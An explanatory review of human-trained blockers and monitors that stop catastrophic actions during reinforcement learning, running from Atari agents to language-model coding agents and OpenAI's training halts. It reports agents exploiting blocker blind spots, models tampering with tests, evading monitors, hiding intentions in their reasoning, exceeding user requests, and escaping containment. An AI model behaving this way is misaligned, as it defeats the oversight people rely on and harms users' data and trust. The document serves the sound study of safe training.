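In Road Runner, the agent gained from the Blocker's misses. The agent receives a penalty when the Blocker stops an action, but it receives the game's usual reward when the Blocker fails to stop one that it should have. If a miss earns points, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent can find one by chance, without any model of the Blocker.

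Held-out labels come from the same beginner as the training labels, so a position missing from one set is probably missing from the other. Both sets may also contain the same kinds of labelling mistakes, in which case a Blocker that has learned those mistakes will look accurate.

The weak spot can look unimportant even if the held-out data include it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the labelled catastrophic actions happens in the top corner, and the Blocker misses all of those and no others. Its miss rate on the held-out data is then 0.1 percent. Once the agent has learned to die only in that corner, the miss rate is 100 percent, although the Blocker hasn't changed.

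### Why the Pong Blocker held

A Blocker can stay reliable when the agent changes, as it did in Pong. Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong Blocker on one A3C agent and then used it to guard others. Some had different network designs or settings, and one used a different learning algorithm, Double DQN. They had trained another to seek out the forbidden zone by rewarding it for going there. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and all these agents still mastered the game.

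The catastrophe in Pong is much simpler than the one in Road Runner, where the coyote can catch the bird in many different places. In Pong, only the height of the paddle matters, and the paddle can enter the forbidden zone only by moving down across the same line. Any agent that tries this produces nearly the same picture as the examples the overseer labelled.

The incentives in Pong also differed from those in Road Runner. Ordinary Pong gives no reward for a low paddle, so the agent would have had no reason to repeat an action that the Blocker had failed to block. The agent that sought out the forbidden zone was a harder test, but it had learned to do this earlier, in a modified version of the game. It had learned to go where the danger was, and where the Blocker had the most training examples, rather than where the Blocker was unreliable. A test closer to Road Runner would have kept rewarding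 the agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was active.

### How many catastrophes does it take to trust a Blocker?

Even if the agent never exploits an error, a small miss rate lets catastrophes through over many attempts. If an agent attempts 1,000 catastrophes and the Blocker misses 1 percent of them, about 10 will happen. The chance that none happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For a 95 percent chance of blocking all 1,000 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

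To find out whether a Blocker is that good, researchers could test it on n labelled catastrophes that it has not seen before. Suppose it catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
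- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

By this rule, researchers need about 3,000 labelled catastrophes without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 20,000, they need about 60,000. A perfect result on all 120 or so of the Pong catastrophes would have ruled out only miss rates above 2.5 percent. (The 0.8 percent given earlier for conformal prediction is an average chance of a miss, not a 95 percent upper limit.)

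If the Blocker misses one catastrophe in the test, the number of examples needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. Retraining the Blocker on the missed example doesn't avoid this, because the retrained Blocker needs a new test.

The rule also assumes that the test catastrophes are independent random samples of those the Blocker will face later. Video frames are not independent, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from 100 near-collisions may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. Training also changes which catastrophes the Blocker faces, which undermines the rule just as it undermines the guarantee from conformal prediction. Even if the Blocker had caught all of the beginner's catastrophes in a test, Saunders and colleagues would have learned very little about how it would handle the agent that found the corner 16 million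 frames later. The rule is more useful for an agent that has stopped learning and works in a stable environment.

### What happens when a policy trains against a learned monitor

Most recent evidence on this problem comes from experiments with language models, in which a monitor flags unwanted answers and the training program penalises them. These penalties shape what the policy learns, as a Blocker's do, but the monitor doesn't block the answers themselves.

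In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems, where it could earn the reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times. With a penalty from an ordinary monitor, the model still learned to tamper in most runs. It had learned to produce answers that the monitor misjudged.

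The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Those with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors do less damage because the policy can't learn to cause them. By the paper's estimate, tampering under the 90 percent artificial monitor would earn 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

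In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the same difference by adding errors to a program that checked arithmetic answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. But when the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled. With another pattern of errors, performance collapsed even though the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

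*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce them. This is true of what the policy learns, but only partly true of preventing catastrophes. A Blocker that randomly missed 10 percent of catastrophic actions might teach the agent nothing harmful, but it would let through about 100 of every 1,000 attempts. A Blocker therefore needs a very low miss rate, and any errors it does make must be ones the agent can't learn to repeat.

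Their survey also gives an example of distribution shift without exploitation. One checker recognised 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one, although nobody had trained either model against it.

Penalties can also lead a model to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on number puzzles that allowed several kinds of cheating, with a monitor that detected only one of them. Penalising that kind eliminated it, but the model then cheated in another way on about 26 percent of attempts. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. Similarly, in Road Runner, the Blocker prevented the familiar trick, but the agent found another.

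To fix this, Ward and colleagues keep the monitor out of the reward. They store what the model learns from flagged answers in extra parameters, which they remove after training. This cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. But the model still cheats during training, so the method suits behaviour that people can tolerate until training ends, not catastrophes.

### Can the Blocker be repaired?

The most direct repair is to bring the human back. Saunders and colleagues suggest several oversight phases, so that the overseer can label new situations as the agent reaches them. But it is hard to know when the overseer should return. In Road Runner, the death rate looked good until the agent found the corner. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried a similar repair, replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. A perfect check on every tenth step kept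 learning from stalling permanently, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

Retraining on known failures helps too, but it leaves other gaps. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained language-model judges on inputs that the judges had wrongly approved. The average number of wrong approvals in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses caused by such approvals stopped. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly approved between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time.

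Another option is to train several Blockers and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues trained four networks with different starting weights and the training data in different orders. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar where there are plenty of labels and may differ elsewhere. The paper presents the four Blockers as a way to measure uncertainty, but its blocking equations use only their average danger score.

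Like extra overseers, extra Blockers add little if they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges a group of J judges is worth, if the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between Blockers' errors is ρ = 0.5, four Blockers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never make them equivalent to more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

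Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge's score is too high by the same amount, the differences between the scores do not change. Four Blockers trained on the same wrong labels could therefore agree that a catastrophic action is safe.

In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), groups of models that scored a language model's answers were more robust when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But the language model still exploited errors that all members shared. Wong and colleagues found that judges not used in training can share such weaknesses. When a policy learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three others fell by 30 to 34 percent. These results suggest varying the Blockers'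 overseers and labelled situations, not just their starting weights.

A program could also hand unfamiliar states back to the human. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar states and return when the agent is about to enter a new area, such as another room in the game Montezuma's Revenge. If the task can wait, the program can block an unfamiliar action and let the human judge it later. This might have worked for the corner in Road Runner, which looked unlike the rest of the screen, but it would not catch a familiar situation that was labelled wrongly. The program that detects unfamiliar states also has to be as reliable as the Blocker was meant to be, because it must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

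The theory of asking for help relies on a similar idea of familiarity. Plaut and colleagues assume that the extra risk of reusing the mentor's action in another situation grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when an input is too unfamiliar, which suits tasks where pausing is safe. But if every input is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be worthwhile. The bound on lost reward also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Each picture for Saunders and colleagues' Blocker contains 25,200 numbers, so somebody would first have to reduce it to a few features that still capture the danger.

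Another option is to remove the reward for getting past the Blocker. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of the programming problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs in which the agent learned to tamper fell from 100 to 60 percent, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Similarly, the Road Runner agent had less to gain from dying if it could play Level 2 well. A designer could also stop counting points from repeated parts of Level 1, but only after learning about the trick.

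Finally, Saunders and colleagues propose that overseers explain what makes an action catastrophic. A bare label lets the network rely on anything in the picture, including the background. An explanation such as "the coyote is about to touch the bird" applies wherever the two are, including in the corner. People who can't state a general safety rule may still be able to say what alarmed them in a particular case. Saunders and colleagues did not test this idea and note that explanations would make labelling more expensive.

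## How much human time does it take, and what reduces it?

The overseer has to watch until there are enough labels to train the Blocker, so Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as the seconds per label times the number of observations. An observation is a state together with the action the agent proposed there.

Most observations are safe, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic examples, and the overseer has to sit through everything that happens between them. If one observation in 100 is catastrophic and the Blocker needs 50 such examples, the overseer must label 5,000 observations. This gives a formula with three factors:

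time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per label, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

The Pong agent started as a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate how much human time it would have taken to train the Blocker on an agent that was this careful from the start, for instance because it had already practised in a similar game. The table also includes the human time needed to collect 3,000 catastrophes, the number required by the rule of three to show that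 a Blocker misses fewer than one in 1,000.

| Agent | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Careful | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |
| Beginner | 166 | 3,000 | about 111 hours |
| Careful | 100,000 | 3,000 | about 7.6 years |

These times assume that somebody watches day and night. In eight-hour shifts, 110 days becomes about 333 working days.

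The careful agent still needs a Blocker, because it would attempt about 1,000 catastrophes over 100 million steps. But the overseer would see only one attempt in about 22 hours of watching, so collecting examples of what the Blocker must stop takes longer as the agent behaves better. People are also most likely to miss a signal when signals are rare.

Agents that learn faster can therefore increase the human time that oversight takes, as Saunders and colleagues point out, but they can also reduce it, because some dangers appear only late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a maze of rooms, walking off a ledge is fatal. The algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the paper estimates that overseeing them would take at least a year. A faster learner would reach those rooms sooner, but it would also stop walking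 off ledges sooner. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that explores systematically and aggressively at first, so that it runs into many kinds of danger early.

In all three Atari games tested, catastrophes occurred right at the start. If the overseer had needed to watch Road Runner until the agent reached Level 2, the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude.

### How fast can a person label?

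Saunders and colleagues assume that nobody can judge an observation in less than a tenth of a second. Xu and colleagues worked at about that limit, or roughly ten labels a second. Human oversight took about three hours each for PuckWorld and a simulated robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged robot. Three hours at ten labels a second yields about 108,000 labels, more than five times as many as in Pong.

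The labellers could go this fast because they labelled only the obstacle as unsafe and didn't have to predict what would happen next. A subjective rule is likely to take longer to apply. If a person needed three seconds to decide whether a lane change was aggressive, 20,000 labels, the number used for Pong, would take almost 17 hours.

### Finding catastrophes sooner

Reducing the number of observations per catastrophe can save much more human time than labelling faster, because that number differs by a factor of 600 between the beginner and the careful agent. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues needed about four and a half hours instead of an estimated 70 because they varied where the agent started.

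Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle. During the labelling phase, they also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn too quickly to stay away. This does no harm in a simulation.

On a real machine, every catastrophic example the overseer labels live is an action they had to stop in time. If the overseer misses 1 percent of such actions, collecting 120 examples leads to about one real catastrophe on average, and collecting 3,000 leads to about 30. Collecting the examples faster does not change these numbers unless it also changes the overseer's miss rate.

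Starting near danger could raise or lower the miss rate. Frequent alarms may keep the overseer alert, but starting close to an obstacle leaves less time to react. If the machine starts at speed, it may already be impossible to stop in time at the first step. A real vehicle should therefore start slowly, or near something soft.

Logs of past accidents would provide examples of catastrophes without causing new ones. Xu and colleagues believe that such logs would reduce the labour considerably, but they did not test this. If logs supplied 100 of the 120 catastrophes for Pong, the overseer would need only about 45 minutes to collect the other 20. With the careful agent, collecting those 20 would still take more than 18 days.

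Logs also probably omit much of what a subjective rule covers. Companies record crashes, but they may not record a lane change that only frightened the driver behind. If they keep ordinary driving footage, people can search it for such moments and label them. The footage must contain the information the Blocker will receive, including the action the driver or agent chose.

A Blocker that learns from fewer examples reduces the third factor. If 12 catastrophes were enough to train it instead of 120, the careful agent would need 11 days of oversight instead of 110. Testing the Blocker would still require the same number of catastrophes.

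### Asking only about unfamiliar behaviour

The overseer spends most of their time on safe observations, many of which look alike. If a program could reliably skip 99 percent of them, the careful agent's 110 days of oversight would shrink to little more than one. But it is hard to choose which observations to skip without hiding a catastrophe from the overseer.

Chirra and colleagues use a simple test for new states in RLSF, their algorithm for learning from safety labels. The program multiplies the numbers that describe a state by a fixed table of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the results. These signs form a short code, which similar states usually share. A state counts as new if the evaluator has never seen one with the same code, and the program requests labels only when a run contains enough new states. As the agent reaches fewer new states, the requests become less frequent,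 so nobody has to set a schedule for them.

In a comparison by Chirra and colleagues, this method used feedback on roughly 1,950 runs. Several alternatives had a budget of 2,000, but none did as well. Some of these picked runs at random, and others picked the runs for which the cost function's estimates were least certain. The comparison used only three training runs per method.

A count of questions can also understate the work. If each run had 1,000 steps and a person watched at 20 steps a second, 1,950 runs would take about 27 hours.

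Two states can also have the same code when one is much more dangerous than the other, because the code depends on the proportions between the numbers in a state, not on their size. Suppose a state contains only a car's speed and its distance from a wall. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from the wall, has the same code as one travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres away. With firm braking, the first stops after about 7 metres but the second needs about 29, so only the second will crash. RLSF uses the code to choose recordings between rounds of training, when a mistake only delays a label. If the code were used to decide when to call a live overseer, the same mistake could lead to a crash.

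Other programs ask for help when they are uncertain what to do. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how this can fail in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, an uncertainty-based method did not ask for help, although the human expert thought help was needed. Later, it asked for help on a bend that the agent could already handle.

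The method AIM learns to predict when the expert would step in. It trains a function to score actions that differ clearly from the expert's as +1 and the expert's own actions as −1. It also passes these scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the agent acts more like the expert, the scores fall and it asks less often. AIM improved on the uncertainty-based method Thrifty-DAgger by 40 percent in both the human effort spent on takeovers and the speed of learning.

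However, AIM needs an expert who can demonstrate the right action, and somebody has to watch the first few runs continuously. AIM also measures how far the agent departs from the expert rather than how dangerous its actions are, so when the agent is driving, a different but equally safe route counts as a large departure.

### What the theory of asking for help guarantees

An agent that asks only about unfamiliar situations can have a proven limit on its risk. The agent that Plaut and colleagues described in 2024 never needs to see a catastrophe, because it learns only from a mentor's answers. It works like this:

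1. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that have disagreed with the mentor.
2. At each step, it draws one policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to check its candidates.

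The human time then depends on how varied the situations are, not on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe, so a careful agent needs no more human time than a reckless one.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features that describe a situation grows. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- share of steps on which the agent asks: T^(−1/(4n + 2))
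- extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor: T^(−1/(2n + 1))

For a run of one million steps, they give these values:

| Features | Share of steps with a question | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

Halving the first bound requires a run 64 times as long with one feature and more than four trillion times as long with ten. These are worst-case limits, and a real task may need far fewer questions, but they guarantee little saving for an agent that sees through a camera.

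The agent must also start with a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's. The proof limits only how much riskier the agent can be than the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The 2024 agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which it might do by standing still. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one, but the new proof allows infinitely many. It shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across a broad class of problems also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, while the share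 of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. This bound, too, gets much worse as the number of features grows.

An overseer who can only judge actions might still serve as a mentor if there are few to choose from. The program could propose the actions in a fixed order until the overseer accepts one, and the agent could learn the policy of always taking the first acceptable action. Proposing actions this way would multiply the number of questions by up to the number of actions, and it would not work for a steering wheel, which can turn to any angle. The policy would also have to belong to the learnable class, and nobody has shown that it would for a subjective rule.

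### How robot training has cut human intervention

The largest measured savings come from robots that learn on real hardware. In HIL-SERL, the 2024 system by Luo, Xu and colleagues, an operator watches a robot arm and takes over whenever it needs help. Newer systems automate much of that help. Lin and colleagues compared four of these newer systems on five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

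| System | Steps controlled by a human | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL, which uses a single demonstration | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 trials and HIL-SERL in 251, a modest improvement. The reduction in human control is much larger, but it should be read with some caution because the rate of human control depends on more than the method. On the whiteboard task, HIL-SERL's rate was 63 percent in this comparison, but *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had reported only 30.5 percent with the same type of robot arm.

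That earlier paper explains what most of the help was for. It argues that the main human cost comes from attempts that are safe but getting nowhere. UniIntervene therefore estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value V between 0 and 1, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of recent shortfalls

Recent steps count for more than older ones. Ignoring that weighting, if the robot should gain 0.02 per step but gains nothing for five steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.1. The risk is then 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9 and the robot has almost finished. When the risk is high enough, the program looks up a similar difficulty in its memory and steers the robot towards a state that led to success. On the five tasks in that paper, humans intervened in 14.6 percent of steps, compared with 34.3 percent under HIL-SERL, and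 the success rate was 88 percent, compared with 81 percent.

This is a sensible way to rescue a stuck robot, but the "risk" in the formula is the risk of wasting time. A car that squeezes through a narrow gap at high speed is making excellent progress, so the program would not intervene.

During training, UniIntervene++ regularly makes the robot work without help to test its current skill. These periods grow longer after several successes and shorter after the robot strays too far or needs a safety stop. On the ring task, the robot's own policy was in control 36 percent of the time at first and 91 percent by the end.

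Averaged over all five tasks, a person or program still intervened on 56 percent of the training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. Programs had taken over nearly all of the interventions, using demonstrations and ready-made plans. When Lin and colleagues removed the plans and allowed no human help, the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks they tried. If nobody can demonstrate the task, the programs also have no demonstrations to use.

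Most of the remaining human takeovers came early in training, when the robot's immature policy could enter unsafe states. Automation had replaced the routine corrections and left a person as the final safeguard. UniIntervene also still needs people for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. In a similar robot system, *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a person supervises the training, decides whether each attempt succeeded, and triggers an emergency reset if the robot gets into danger.

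The percentages in the table also count only the steps on which a human controlled the robot, not the time spent watching it. In a 100-minute training run, 54.03 percent means 54 minutes at the controls and 0.77 percent means 46 seconds. If the operator has to be ready to stop the arm at any moment, each run takes 100 minutes of their time.

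## Does the method carry over to training language-model agents?

The agents that Saunders and colleagues trained chose among a few joystick moves. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents that search the web, edit files and run software. These agents can delete data or publish something private while they are still learning, so they too need a safeguard that stops harmful actions before they happen.

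### How a language model learns to use tools

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. In one attempt, the model might search the files, change a line, run the tests, find that one still fails and change another line. At the end, a grader, which may be just the tests, gives the attempt a reward. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the choices in the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The state is all the text so far, and the model is the policy.

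### Which parts of the scheme have a counterpart?

| Part of the scheme | In Pong | In an agent that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| State | picture of the game | the user's request and everything since |
| Proposed action | "down" | a command to delete files |
| Catastrophe | paddle near the bottom | deleting something the user wanted to keep |
| Blocker | small network trained on labels | language model with written instructions |
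| Replacement action | "up" | a refusal, after which the agent tries something else |

A command is easier to intercept than a move in a game. It exists as text before it has any effect, so the surrounding program can hold it for a second or an hour while a person decides whether to allow it. If the command would delete a file, the file will usually still be there after the wait. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had to slow their games down.

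The limits are often subjective. A common one is that the agent should not go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on incidents inside the company with Claude Code, a tool that lets a language model write and run software. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of a project, and it tried to delete versions stored on a shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either command would have been fine if the user had clearly asked for it, so a list of forbidden commands can't express the rule.

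In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides whether such commands may run. Anthropic calls it "a substitute for a human approver". The classifier is an existing language model given written instructions, whereas the Blocker in Pong learned its rule from thousands of labels. The instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and guidance on what counts as permission. For example, anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

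Using a language model as the classifier narrows the problem of rules that nobody can write down, because the model can apply a sentence such as "Do not exceed the request" to particular cases without a formula. People still have to check whether it applies the sentence as they would, so their verdicts test the classifier even if they don't train it.

After a block, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. This resembles Road Runner, where the agent had to choose again. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program escalates to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

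Language-model agents also have something like non-local catastrophes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked alone for long periods and took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence and can pause the session. Unlike Xu and colleagues' program, which simulates future steps, this monitor mostly checks steps the model has already taken. The monitor therefore needs no dynamics model of the computer, but some of the steps have already happened by the time it reacts.

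### Why a person cannot approve every action

Suppose a training run contains 100 million commands and a person needs five seconds to judge each one. That takes 500 million seconds, or about 69 working years of 2,000 hours. A rich laboratory could hire a thousand people for three and a half weeks, but they would apply many different standards. Waiting for their judgments would also add almost 17 minutes to an attempt with 200 commands. Five seconds is also very little time to understand a command in a long piece of work.

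The original scheme avoids most of this labour because the person leaves once the Blocker has enough labels. But collecting those labels still takes a long time if the agent seldom does anything unacceptable. If it does so once in 10,000 commands, one person would need about ten months to collect 120 examples, as in Pong. Collecting the 3,000 needed to show that a classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take almost 21 working years. Written instructions can replace the 120 training examples, but the 3,000 are still needed to test the classifier.

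### How well do people and classifiers judge an agent's commands?

The most detailed figures come from the use of Claude Code and from a study of its approval requests. They cover models that had already been trained, so they are evidence about the judges but not about an agent that learns from being blocked.

Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look at plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

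To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands.

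| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. As the testers' attention faded, their catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so a tired person behind a classifier adds very little protection.

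These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so owners of valuable data may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

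The classifier does worse on the subjective limit. In earlier tests, Anthropic used 52 real commands that had gone beyond what a user wanted and 10,000 ordinary commands from its employees' work. The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
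| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine of 52 commands, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. It may also be higher than measured, because Anthropic used the same 52 commands to adjust the first check. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" proposed changes, for instance, is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

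Anthropic accepts the extra misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. That makes sense for a product whose users can switch the checks off if they are interrupted too often. Training has no such users, so a laboratory could use the cautious first check alone, provided that the agent can still learn when the check blocks one in 12 harmless commands.

Even so, neither version comes close to preventing every catastrophe. If one in 10,000 of the 100 million commands is unacceptable, the agent attempts 10,000 unacceptable commands. At the measured rates, about 660 get past the first check when it is used alone, and 1,700 get through when both checks are used. Training could make this worse if the agent learned to exploit what the checks miss, as the agent did in Road Runner.

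### Halting whole training runs

OpenAI has twice paused training of its latest models after incidents in which models acted outside the environments meant to contain them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The second pause came in late September, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported.

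Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs above a certain level of capability:

1. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token.
2. They pass possible problems on to slower and more thorough automated investigators, which examine the commands, the written reasoning and the whole sequence.
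3. If a serious breach looks likely, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, and a person judges only the few cases that get through them. When the people are unsure, the default is to stop, for the same reason that Saunders and colleagues chose a low threshold. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models.

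Someone also has to be able to carry out a decision to stop a job. The "kill switch" failed in the September incident, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) that a job has to request each new piece of output from the model, and that the system refuses the next request from any job on its stop list. If Control Room itself breaks down, the system refuses every request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which comes from stored permissions that take a while to expire.

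An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more in those 35 seconds. The human decision takes far longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. The agent could issue 720 commands in that hour. Halting can keep an incident from growing, but it can't stop the first harmful action, which is the Blocker's job.

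According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Engineers can state the rule "no internet access" exactly, so this safeguard works like a shield.

A halt resembles the safety driver's decision to end an episode. A needless halt is much more disruptive than a needless block, which stops only one command, because it also interrupts all the harmless attempts in the same job. A halt is also a poor way to teach the model, because if the laboratory discards the halted attempt, the model learns nothing from it and may do the same thing again when the run resumes.

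OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that people judge any frontier reinforcement-learning run before it continues, using structured safety documentation produced by the laboratory. In the long term, this documentation would be modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

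### What happens when the penalty falls on the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can search it for signs of unwanted behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks where it could take shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised reasoning that revealed a shortcut, the model learned to hide its intention and went on taking shortcuts. They therefore advise against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning during training.

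The penalty r* for blocked actions carries a similar risk, because there too the agent loses reward only for what somebody or something detects.

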